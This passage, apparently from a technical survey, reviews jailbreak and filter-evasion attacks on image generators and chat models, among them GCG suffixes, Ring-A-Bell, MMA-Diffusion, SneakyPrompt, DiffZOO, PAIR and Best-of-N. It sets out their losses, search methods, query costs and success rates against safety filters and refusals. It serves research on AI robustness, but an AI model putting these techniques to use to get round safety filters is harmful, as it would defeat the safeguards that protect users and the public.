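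The filter could miss even the concepts it covered, because one embedding describes the whole picture and every unrelated detail moves it away from any single concept. A similar filter for cats might block a close-up of a cat but pass a crowded street with a cat in one corner. Rando and colleagues suggest checking segments of the picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give forbidden content more weight. The filter also blocked harmless pictures, rejecting 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's or with "a man".

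Anyone who has the vectors, the thresholds and CLIP can compute H(y) as often as they like, so a service that adopts the filter unchanged gives attackers a perfect surrogate for that component. Hiding the words did not prevent this, because the computation needs only their vectors, but it did keep honest developers from learning that the filter ignored violence. The filter's developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users the explicit terms. In reply, Rando and colleagues cited an old principle of computer security, that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its parts, and argued for full documentation. Their argument is strongest for documenting which categories the filter covers, and a company can do that without releasing the thresholds.

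### The embedding-similarity loss

Let τ(x) be the text encoder's embedding of a prompt x, and x₀ the original request. The proxy loss behind most of the early attacks on image generators is

L(x) = 1 − cos(τ(x), τ(x₀)).

Suppose a toy encoder gives each prompt two numbers, one for cats and one for pianos, and the request for a cat asleep on a piano has the embedding (4, 3). A reworded prompt at (3, 4) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 and a loss of 0.04. A prompt for an empty piano, at (0, 5), has a cosine of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4.

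This proxy suits Stable Diffusion well because the prompt influences the picture only through the encoder's output. Two prompts with identical outputs give the same picture from the same starting noise. A loss of zero nearly guarantees the same picture, but not completely, because the cosine ignores the length of the vectors.

The formula does not include the prompt filter F. The loss is lowest when x is x₀, the plain request, which a working filter flags, so the attacker must add a rule that keeps the search away from x₀, such as a list of banned words. That is enough if F only checks words. If F instead classifies embeddings, lowering the loss hurts the attacker because F is also likely to flag a prompt that closely matches the request.

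The formula also leaves out the generated picture. According to *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024), prompts are scattered in text-feature space but cluster by subject in image-feature space, so the similarity between two texts only roughly predicts how similar their pictures are. *PLA* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the form 1 − cos but compared the request with the generated picture, which required querying the target model.

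In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) instead made the cosine as small as possible, so that the picture would no longer match the words. They did this by choosing five characters to append to a harmless prompt. Their attack ran only the text encoder, so it needed no queries, whereas an earlier attack had needed 10,000 per prompt.

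Zhuang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the original prompt, averaging over 20 prompts with ten pictures each. The score was 0.277 without an attack, 0.271 with random characters and 0.203 with their best search method, a genetic algorithm. This method keeps a pool of candidates and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. A second version of the attack removed one chosen object from the picture. For this version, they compared ten sentences with and without the object, found the embedding coordinates that shifted consistently, and minimised the cosine similarity over those coordinates alone.

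In one case, adding characters to a prompt for a bicycle by a brick wall produced a picture resembling a robot. Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether the word "wall" plus an added letter had spelled the name of the robot film *WALL-E*. Appending the film's name barely changed the CLIP score (0.293 to 0.291), while the characters found by the search lowered it to 0.217. The effect came from a quirk of the encoder rather than from the film's name.

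This attack belongs in the top left cell of the grid, which holds proxies computed on a surrogate, although the surrogate was the same encoder that Stable Diffusion used. It involved no filter and no forbidden content. Like an untargeted attack on a classifier, it only had to make the result wrong.

### From vectors back to words

A text encoder first looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. An attacker who has the weights can optimise those vectors directly by gradient descent. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that such attacks on chat models were easy to construct. But public services accept text, not vectors, and the optimised vectors usually don't match any tokens in the table.

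Rounding each vector to the nearest token can raise the loss again after optimisation has lowered it. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with the values 0, 2, 5 and 12, a prompt has two tokens a and b, and the loss is (a + b − 5)². Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both values equally and stops at (2.5, 2.5), where the loss is zero. The nearest token to 2.5 is 2, so rounding gives the prompt (2, 2), which has a loss of 1. Rounding misses the prompt (0, 5), which has a loss of zero, because it is farther from (2.5, 2.5) than (2, 2) is.

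Direct search stays on real tokens and uses the gradient only for advice. At (0, 0) the derivative for each position is −10, so the gradient predicts the following effects of replacing one 0:

| New token | Predicted change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | −16 |
| 5 | −50 | −25 |
| 12 | −120 | +24 |

The gradient ranks 12 first because it is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Token searches therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then compute the exact loss for a sample of them and keep the best, which here is 5.

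The PEZ method combines the two approaches by adjusting continuous vectors with gradients computed at the nearest real tokens. When Zou and colleagues tested whether it could make two open chat models produce an exact specified text, PEZ never succeeded, while their own token search succeeded for 88% of the texts on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama 2 7B. Results on image generators are less one-sided, as the next attack shows, and some later work, such as *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024), still optimised vectors.

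### Ring-A-Bell and the direction of a concept

Companies and researchers had also begun to alter the generators themselves so that they could no longer draw certain things. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, looked for prompts that bring the removed content back, using only a public CLIP text encoder. They estimated what a concept adds to an embedding:

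ĉ = (1/N) · Σ [τ(text i with the concept) − τ(text i without it)].

For cats, one pair might be "a cat on a sofa" and "a sofa". Subtracting the second embedding from the first removes most of the sofa, and averaging over many pairs leaves a direction, ĉ, that means roughly "cat". Ring-A-Bell adds a multiple of ĉ to a prompt's embedding, then uses a genetic algorithm to find real tokens whose embedding is as close as possible to the sum. The search keeps 200 candidates for 3,000 generations, which takes about 600,000 encoder evaluations and no queries to the target.

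Hsu and colleagues started from 95 prompts for sexual content and 250 for violence and generated one picture from each, so the results are ASR-1. The results on the ordinary Stable Diffusion model were as follows.

| | No filter | With Stable Diffusion's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, original prompts | 52.6% | 7.4% |
| Sexual content, Ring-A-Bell | 93.7% | 30.5% |
| Violence, original prompts | 60.4% | 56.8% |
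| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 96.4% | 82.8% |

The filter stopped about two thirds of the sexual pictures and few of the violent ones, as expected from its list of concepts. Ring-A-Bell's loss doesn't include the filter, yet the share of forbidden pictures that passed the filter rose from 14% to 33%. The new pictures may have been further from the filter's 17 vectors, or the judge may have counted some harmless ones as sexual. An adaptation of the attack by Zhuang and colleagues did no better than the original prompts, scoring 51.6% for sexual content without the filter.

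On generators with removed concepts, the rates varied widely. Against ESD, a strong method that retrains the model to remove a concept, Ring-A-Bell's rate for sexual content was 35.8%, and 9.5% with the filter added. Hsu and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ. For sexual content, the two tied on ordinary Stable Diffusion, PEZ did better on three of the seven altered versions, and the genetic algorithm did better on the other four. For violence, the genetic algorithm did better on every model.

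The results on online services were much weaker. Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of the prompts for sexual content until the researchers edited them. Hsu and colleagues report no success rates for these services, only the average number of tokens they had to change per prompt, which was 36.75 for Midjourney, 44.5 for DALL·E 2 and 33.5 for Gen-2. The offline search supplied a starting point, and the researchers did much of the remaining work by hand, presumably using the services' replies to find edits that worked.

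### MMA-Diffusion and the banned words

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) set a stricter criterion for success, because the picture had to match a specific request. Its text attack uses the embedding-similarity loss directly. It starts from random tokens, shortlists replacements by gradient, computes the loss for a sample of them and keeps the best. To deal with F, it bars a list of sensitive words from the search, which amounts to assuming that the prompt filter is also a word list.

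Yang and colleagues built prompts for 1,000 requests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then sent them to two other open generators. ASR-4, averaged over three judges, was 83.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 73.7% on the larger SDXL and 76.7% on SLD, which steers images away from forbidden concepts during generation. According to Yang and colleagues, the prompts transfer to SDXL because text encoders trained on similar data learn similar embedding spaces.

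One of the three judges was Stable Diffusion's own output filter. For 80.4% of the prompts on version 1.5, it flagged at least one of four pictures, which it would have blocked if it had been running. The text attack was not designed to pass an output filter, and its scores on open models are closer to a measure of how often the generator produced forbidden pictures than of end-to-end success.

Yang and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 30 requests to test two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. Each prompt produced four pictures, which people judged. A request counted as successful if any of its ten prompts worked, which gave success rates of 83.3% on Midjourney and 90.0% on Leonardo.Ai. The rates per prompt were lower and depended heavily on the subject.

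| Subject and service | Bypass rate | Success among prompts that passed | Success among all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, Midjourney | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Sexual, Leonardo.Ai | 64% | 59% | 38% |
| Bloody, Midjourney | 55% | 50% | 28% |
| Real people, Midjourney | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Real people, Leonardo.Ai | 100% | 58% | 58% |

Midjourney filtered sexual content most strictly, and about two in fifty of those prompts worked there. Across all 300 prompts, about 32% succeeded on Midjourney and 72% on Leonardo.Ai. Both companies have since replaced the models that Yang and colleagues tested, and OpenAI has replaced DALL·E 2. On newer services, the gap between how many prompts pass the filters and how many succeed can be even wider, as with the MMA-Diffusion prompts that Li and colleagues tried on GPT-image-2.

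The loss does not measure whether the generated image shows the right person. Neither service blocked any of the prompts for real people, but the search had excluded the person's name, and the remaining words often produced someone associated with that person. Prompts aimed at Joe Biden often produced images of Barack Obama, even though their embeddings were close to the request's.

MMA-Diffusion's second attack targets programs that edit a user's picture. It makes small changes to that picture so that the edited result passes the output filter. The attacker runs the full generator and filter and lowers only the similarities that exceed their thresholds. This is close to the top right cell of the grid, since the attacker works on a copy of the whole image pipeline. However, the loss covers only passing the filter, and the prompt determines the content. When the copy was exact, ASR-4 was 88.5%.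 Against two output filters that the attack had not used, it fell to 30.9% and 20.0%. *Mirage* (2026) objects that the method assumes inside information about the filter. It also notes that the text attack produces prompts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability, which a prompt filter could also check.

### What the right encoder was worth

Papers of this period called such attacks black-box because the attacks did not use the generator. In *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the attacks still used part of the target, Stable Diffusion's own text encoder. They built a similar attack, which used a concept direction and searched for tokens to put before the prompt. They ran it with three different encoders and 142 prompts against the version of Stable Diffusion trained with ESD to forget nudity.

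| Attack on the ESD model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 10.6% |
| Random characters | 38.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, with BERT | 40.9% |
| Ma and colleagues, with T5 | 48.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell, best of three settings | 53.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, with the target's CLIP encoder | 67.2% |

BERT and T5 are public encoders that Google trained on text alone. With BERT, the attack beat random characters by three points, or about four prompts, which could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues' random baseline suggests that most of the attack's advantage over random text came from having the right encoder, although they call the attack effective with any encoder. The baseline took about 29 minutes per prompt, so it presumably tried many strings rather than one.

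An attacker can therefore expect these losses to work less well when a service keeps its encoder private. The CLIP results provide little evidence about that case, because the attacker's "surrogate" was an exact copy of the encoder, the component that mattered most.

### The agreeing phrase

A chat model offers no embedding that settles the answer in advance, so attackers needed another proxy. Zou and colleagues used the opening of the reply. Safety training teaches a model to begin with a refusal when a request is forbidden, and they reasoned that a model which begins by agreeing will usually go on to comply. Their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), leaves the request x₀ unchanged and searches for a suffix s to put after it. If t₁, …, t_m are the tokens of an agreeing phrase, the loss is

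L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_m | x₀, s) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x₀, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Suppose an assistant may not discuss cats and the target phrase has three tokens. Without a suffix, the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.9, so the phrase has a probability of 0.00072 and the loss is 7.2. Most of that loss comes from the first token, so a suffix that raises only that token's probability, to 0.5, cuts the loss to 1.0.

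Zou and colleagues chose a target phrase in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. A complete forbidden answer would be a poor target, since it fits only one request and many other answers to that request would do. The first word alone would be too short, because a suffix could make the model begin by agreeing while changing the subject to something harmless.

GCG searches over tokens as described above. It differs from the earlier method AutoPrompt mainly in considering replacements at every position of the suffix at each step, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position beforehand. On the exact-text test, that change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2. GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations for a single request on a single open model. A company would notice that many queries to its service from one user,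 but it can't see evaluations run on the attacker's own computer.

To get a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several requests and several models:

minimise over s: Σⱼ Σₖ Lⱼₖ(s), for requests j and open models k.

They start with one request and add another only when the suffix works on the current ones. The sum serves the same purpose as the ensembles that Liu and colleagues had used on image classifiers. A suffix trained on 25 requests with one model worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama 2.

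### Transfer to commercial chat models

The attack by Zou and colleagues drew attention because it transferred to models whose weights they had never seen. They measured these success rates on 388 new requests.

| Target | Request alone | One suffix, built on four open models | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
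| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last column is a best-of-four result, and for PaLM 2 Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers to each prompt, which allows up to 32 attempts per request. They told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the attack before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working. The companies have since replaced all five models.

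GPT-3.5 was a favourable target because Vicuna's developers had trained their model on conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues warned that this effect might make their comparison of targets misleading. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to find out whether those models were more robust or just less like Vicuna. Other researchers retested GCG's transfer in 2024 and 2025.

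GCG also sits in the top left cell of the grid, and its loss covers nothing after the agreeing phrase. A model can produce the phrase and then refuse, or write something useless. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, sometimes by human judgment, but the search itself did not check for this.

The loss also doesn't include a filter. Claude's public chat page, unlike Anthropic's interface for developers, seemed to run the user's text through a separate filter that often blocked the request before the model produced anything. Zou and colleagues thought attackers would learn to beat the model and the filter together, as they had with detectors for adversarial images. One of them reworded by hand the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, taking at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work.

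The longest runs gave the clearest evidence against relying on the proxy. Over the first half of the 500 steps, the loss on the open models fell sharply and success on the commercial models rose. Over the second half, the loss kept falling slowly, but success on the commercial models declined. The suffix was overfitting to Vicuna and Guanaco, the two families of open models used in the search, and no measurement on those models could show when to stop.

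## 2023 to 2025: attacks that query the running system

An attacker who tests each candidate on the real service finds out immediately when a proxy has stopped helping. Zou and colleagues could not tell this from the loss on their open models. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers adapted most of the query attacks on image classifiers to generators and chat models, and added new ones, such as having a language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. These methods differ widely in how many queries they need, and in whether they use the target's replies to measure success or to compute another proxy.

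### Deriving the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and makes the rewarded actions more likely. Here an action is a prompt, and the policy p_θ(x) is the probability of sending prompt x, which depends on adjustable numbers θ. If r(x) is the average reward for x, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(x) · r(x),

summed over all possible prompts. Only p_θ depends on θ, so

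dJ/dθ = Σ r(x) · dp_θ(x)/dθ.

The attacker cannot compute this sum, because it includes every prompt that nobody has sent. But dp/dθ equals p · d(log p)/dθ, and substituting that gives

dJ/dθ = Σ p_θ(x) · r(x) · d/dθ log p_θ(x) = E[R · d/dθ log p_θ(x)].

The sum is now an average over the prompts that the policy actually sends, and the attacker can estimate it from the replies.

In the cat example, where the attacker sends prompt B with probability a and prompt A otherwise, the true gradient is 0.188. At a = 0.5, each success contributes 2 or −2 to the estimate. The mean square is 4 · (0.5 · 0.20 + 0.5 · 0.012) = 0.424, so the variance is 0.424 − 0.188² ≈ 0.389. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 0.389/0.05², or about 155 queries with one-bit replies.

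Subtracting a constant from every reward is a standard way to reduce the number of queries needed. It leaves the average estimate unchanged because the derivative of log p averages to zero. If the attacker subtracts 0.106, the mean reward at a = 0.5, failures also carry information and about 137 queries are enough. Either way, these queries cover only one step for a policy with a single adjustable number.

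A realistic policy picks the words of a prompt one after another. The probability of the prompt is the product of the word probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so every word in a successful prompt gets the same credit whether or not it helped, which adds more noise.

### SneakyPrompt

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, used this estimator against image generators. (This is not the Yang who led the work on MMA-Diffusion.) Their search starts from a request that the filters block, and a small neural network, the policy, proposes replacements for the words most likely to have caused the block. After the q-th query, out of at most Q = 60, the reward is

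r = CLIP similarity between the returned picture and the original request, if the filters pass the prompt

r = −q/(10Q), if they block it.

After each query, the policy is updated with one gradient step on the loss −r · ln p(x), the single-sample version of the estimator above. If the filters keep blocking, the search lets the policy replace one more word. The search stops when the picture is similar enough to the request, when the reward stops changing, or when too much of the request has been replaced.

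The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 200 sexual or otherwise disturbing requests, plus 100 harmless ones about cats and dogs to test a filter that blocked those animals. They attacked Stable Diffusion with each of six filters, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 through its public interface. The "reuse" column gives the share of attempts that passed when the researchers resent successful prompts.

| Filter | Blocked without an attack | Bypass rate, new search | Bypass rate, reuse | Mean queries |
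|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 63% | 100% | 69.4% | 9.5 |
| List of banned words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.8% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 71.5% | 17.2 |
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings of the image | 82% | 100% | 69.7% | 22.3 |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 81% | 99.4% | 59.3% | 17.3 |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.2% | 100% | 24.5 |

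On Stable Diffusion, the reuse rate is 100% for filters that check the prompt and lower for filters that check the image, which varies randomly with each run. DALL·E 2's reuse rate is also 100%, which suggests that most of its blocking happened before image generation.

It is unclear how closely these bypass rates match success rates, because the two versions of Yang and colleagues' paper define the bypass rate differently but report the same figures. The first version counts only prompts that passed the filter and kept the forbidden content, and divides by the number of queries. The later version counts every prompt that passed and divides by the number of prompts.

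To check content, they report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ; lower values mean the sets are more alike. Pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the requests without a filter scored 113 against a collection of real sensitive images, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. On DALL·E 2, pictures from new searches scored 187 and those from reused prompts scored 243. FID also depends on the generator's style and the number of pictures, but the rise from 187 to 243 suggests that some reused prompts passed the filter without producing what the attacker wanted.

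On Stable Diffusion with its own filter, Yang and colleagues compared the policy with simpler ways of choosing words:

| Search | Bypass rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 100% | 9.5 |
| Words chosen at random | 100% | 1,094 |
| Beam search on embedding similarity | 87.4% | 405 |
| Greedy search on embedding similarity | 78.2% | 189 |
| Three older attacks on text classifiers | 93.6–100% | 28–43 |

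The greedy and beam searches chose words by how close they brought the prompt to the request, as measured by a public text encoder. They used fewer queries than choosing words at random but failed more often, possibly because words close to the request tend to produce pictures that the filter also catches. On DALL·E 2, none of the older attacks got past the filter more than 1% of the time.

The difference between 9.5 and 1,094 queries is not strong evidence for the policy gradient, because a randomly initialised network can't have learned much about tens of thousands of words from nine or ten single-sample updates. The policy-gradient version also had early-stopping rules that the random search apparently lacked. These let it return the best prompt found so far even if the picture had not reached the similarity threshold. Yang and colleagues credit both early stopping and learning for the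 reduction in queries, but their experiment does not separate the two.

In a variant of the attack, the reward compared the text of the two prompts using a public encoder, and the attacker queried the target only after a candidate had scored well on this reward. This cut the mean number of queries from 9.5 to 2.2, while the bypass rate fell only to 96.4%. But the returned pictures were further from the request, with FID relative to unfiltered pictures of the same requests rising from 108 to 149. The bypass rate on reuse also fell, from 69.4% to 55.3%.

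The choice of encoder also mattered less than in Ma and colleagues' zero-query attack. When the attacker's CLIP encoder differed from the target's, the search still passed the filter every time with the same number of queries, though the images were slightly less similar to unfiltered ones (an FID of 108 instead of 97). Both encoders belonged to the CLIP family, so the result may not hold for an unrelated encoder.

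Yang and colleagues conclude that larger filters are harder to bypass, but they tested only six filters of different kinds, which is too few to establish the trend. The text classifier, with 67 million parameters, was the hardest of the open filters to bypass, which fits the trend. But the classifier on CLIP embeddings took more queries to bypass than the ordinary image classifier, even though it had a tenth as many parameters.

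### When nearly everything fails

Suppose every prompt the policy can currently produce has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. With a budget of 60 queries, the attacker has a 94% chance of seeing no success. R is then zero for every query, so the estimated gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. Penalizing failure doesn't help, because when every prompt gets the same reward, the average gradient is zero and the policy changes only by chance.

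Comparing candidates is no easier. To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist), each candidate needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

queries. For 2% against 1.2%, the expression in square brackets is 0.0315 and the squared difference is 0.000064, which gives about 3,850 queries for each candidate. That buys a single comparison, between two prompts that both nearly always fail. Telling prompt B, at 20%, from prompt A takes about 38 queries each.

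The main weakness of a pass-or-fail objective is that it works well once the attacker is near a good prompt but gives almost no guidance on how to get there. SneakyPrompt responds by replacing more and more of the request, which makes a pass more likely but also increases the risk that the picture no longer matches the original request. Most other attacks from these years use a more graded signal, either from probabilities or scores that the service reveals or from a judge the attacker supplies.

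### Zeroth-order estimation with words and pictures

In *DiffZOO*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shared Ma and colleagues' objection to attacks that use the target's own text encoder, and returned to the finite-difference estimator from the work on classifiers. To make small steps possible, they gave each word of the prompt a probability of being replaced and each possible substitute a weight. The attacker changes these continuous numbers slightly, draws prompts from them, and has a detector score the returned pictures. The objective is therefore measured on the target and is close to the attack's actual outcome.

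The published formula's step size is too small to give a reliable estimate. The formula changes each probability by about one part in a hundred thousand, which almost never alters the words drawn. If the attacker redraws the words for each query, the two scores differ mainly by chance, and the formula magnifies that difference by dividing it by a tiny number. Averaging a few hundred such differences is unlikely to recover a useful direction.

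A control experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They substituted words at random and tested as many finished prompts as the full method did. They used 100 sexual and 100 violent prompts on six versions of Stable Diffusion from which researchers had tried to remove such content. The table gives the mean success rate across the six versions.

| Attack | Sexual content | Violence |
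|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 48.7% | 23.2% |
| Random substitution | 49.8% | 80.2% |
| DiffZOO | 58.3% | 93.3% |

Random substitution accounts for most of the result. On sexual content, Dang and colleagues claim an 8.5-point advantage over earlier work, but that is the margin over their own random control. They report an average of 42.67% for Ring-A-Bell, although the six rates they list average 48.7%. The full method took 40.3 hours on that content, and the control took 2.2. They do not report query totals, but their settings imply at least 1,920 queries to estimate gradients in a full run, compared with 48 to test finished prompts.

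Being able to test up to 48 prompts is itself an advantage. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures would flag at least one of 48 about 62% of the time, so some of the successes of both DiffZOO and the control may be detector errors. Ring-A-Bell, which has the right text encoder, still beat DiffZOO on sexual content for three of the six generators.

The researchers also report tests on "online services", but they ran these on older open-source versions of the systems, with 20 prompts per subject, because the live services limited or refused queries. Random substitution beat the full method in three of the four comparisons.

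Zer0-Jack, also from 2024, applied finite differences to a more suitable input, the image a user gives to a chat model. Pixels can be changed in small steps, and the attack scores each step by the probability the model assigns to an agreeing reply, which changes smoothly. Zer0-Jack reports 95% success on the open model MiniGPT-4. The attack can be used on a commercial service only if the service reveals token probabilities.

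### Modelling the replies

Bayesian optimisation makes more use of each reply by fitting a statistical model to all of them. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a paper on making chat models waste computing power, describes the method as combining a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the objective for prompts the attacker has not sent, with an acquisition function that uses the predictions to choose the next query. The literature calls the statistical model a "surrogate", but the attacker builds it only from the target's replies, with no prior information about the target.

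The predicted score of a new prompt x is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the scores so far, K holds the similarities between the prompts already sent, and k(x) holds their similarities to x. Suppose the attacker has tried two unrelated prompts, which scored 0.5 and 0. A new prompt with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to them has a predicted score of 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.4 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² − 0.1² = 0.35. Another, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.1, has a predicted score of only 0.05 but a variance of 0.98. The acquisition function weighs the better prediction against the greater uncertainty, since an uncertain prompt might turn out to be far better than predicted.

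Maus and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to image generators in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023). They searched for meaningless strings that made the generator draw a chosen class of object, and scored each string on the target's output, but their pipeline had no safety filter. When Yang and colleagues ran the method against Stable Diffusion's filter, it produced no forbidden pictures in 5,000 queries. A model fitted to thousands of identical failures predicts failure everywhere, so the acquisition function can only use the model's uncertainty to choose the next query. GASP (2024) applied Bayesian optimisation to chat models. It searches a continuous space of readable suffixes, where similar points should give similar results, and trains a suffix generator on what it finds.

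### Reading probabilities, and a direct comparison with transfer

Some chat services reveal the probability the model assigned to each token. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used these probabilities in a simple attack. They put the request in a hand-written template, added a suffix, and changed a few of the suffix's tokens at random, keeping each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. With at most about 10,000 queries per attempt, they reported 100% success on many models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge. The template contributed to this success rate, so the rate does not measure the random search alone.

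*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) presents the clearest test of querying against transfer. It adapts GCG, the token search by Zou and colleagues, which needs gradients only to shortlist candidates. The adapted attack uses a local open model to make the shortlist, then selects from it using the target's own probabilities. This surrogate reduces the number of queries, as in the hybrid attacks on image classifiers.

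The test was hard because the model had to produce an exact harmful string from a list of 574. It resembles a targeted attack on a classifier, and scoring it needs no judge.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transfer only | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 0% |
| GCG, transfer only | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 2B | 0% |
| Surrogate plus queries | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 38.8% |
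| Surrogate plus queries | Vicuna 7B | The same model | 79.1% |

Transfer failed completely, even between two sizes of one model family. Combining the same surrogate with queries succeeded on more than a third of the strings, but the query limit was high, at 500 rounds of 512 candidates per string, or up to 256,000 scored prompts.

Hayase and colleagues had to use about 1/400 as many queries on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, or roughly 650 scored prompts per string. The success rate was 79.6% for at most 10 cents per string and 86.0% for at most 20 cents, and the total for all 574 strings was about $80. Their local model, Mistral 7B without safety training, helped to pick candidates worth paying for, though it would have been useless for a transfer attack because it has no refusals to overcome.

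Much of this success came from a good starting point. For 28% of the strings, a prompt designed to elicit the string worked without any search. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings. The service also did not always give the same output for the same input, so only about 90% of the prompts worked when the researchers tried them again.

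The attack also depended on what the interface revealed. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the probabilities from a combination of features that OpenAI changed in March 2024. They report that an attacker could still recover the probabilities after the change, but at a much higher cost. Like withholding scores from attackers of image classifiers, the change makes attacks harder to find but leaves the model just as vulnerable to them.

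They also attacked filters, without using a local model. OpenAI's moderation service scores a text for each forbidden category and flags it if any score passes an undisclosed threshold. The attacker added a suffix and minimised the sum of the scores, a proxy that does not require knowing the thresholds. After 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, one suffix built on 20 harmful strings kept 99.2% of 554 new strings from being flagged. About a third of the strings had passed without any suffix. On Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, suffixes built for individual strings kept 87% from being flagged after 320 queries, compared with 91% on OpenAI's service. Optimising the bypass rate often produces text that passes the filter but loses the harmful content. These attacks avoided that problem because they left the harmful text in place, but they were tested only on a filter, without a generator.

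Hayase and colleagues conclude that a defence that only blocks transfer attacks will not be effective. They also note that their suffixes look like random tokens, so a filter that blocks improbable text would catch the attack in its published form.

### Rewriting and repeating

All of these searches reduce a refusal to a number or get no information from it, but a language model can read the text of the refusal. In PAIR (Chao and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores how fully the reply meets the original request. The first model then uses the prompt, reply and score to write an improved version. This usually takes about twenty queries, hence the paper's title, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) generates several rewrites at each step and saves queries by having a judge discard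 those that have strayed from the request before they are sent to the target.

These attacks need far fewer queries than GCG for two reasons. The writing model has already learned what requests look like and how people rephrase them, so it searches among sensible sentences instead of arbitrary tokens. The judge's graded score also distinguishes an outright refusal from a partial answer, whereas a pass-or-fail objective counts both as failures. But any errors in the judge's scores mislead the search. Hayase and colleagues add that such methods do not make a model produce an exact string, so their success rates are for an easier task.

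OptJail, described in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), extended prompt rewriting to image generators that filter both text and images. A language model revises the prompt using the text filter's decisions and the CLIP similarity between the request and the image, so the feedback again combines the target's decisions with a proxy score.

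Best-of-N Jailbreaking (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to the surface of a request, sends each version, and stops when a judge finds a forbidden answer. The attack does not use earlier replies to choose later changes. The paper reports that, with up to 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. Over that many attempts, rare safeguard failures and judge errors both accumulate, so a person has to check the answers. Because the attack depends on repeated attempts, providers have reason to count flagged attempts across a whole account instead of judging each request alone.

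### What the searches actually optimised

Researchers often call an attack "end-to-end" when it queries the whole target, but many of these attacks used that access to measure a proxy.

| Attack | Reply used | Quantity optimised | Cell of the grid | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Block or picture | CLIP similarity of the picture, with a penalty for blocks | Target, proxy | 2–25 on average |
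| Dang and colleagues | Picture | Detector's verdict on the picture | Target, outcome | At least 1,920 in a full run |
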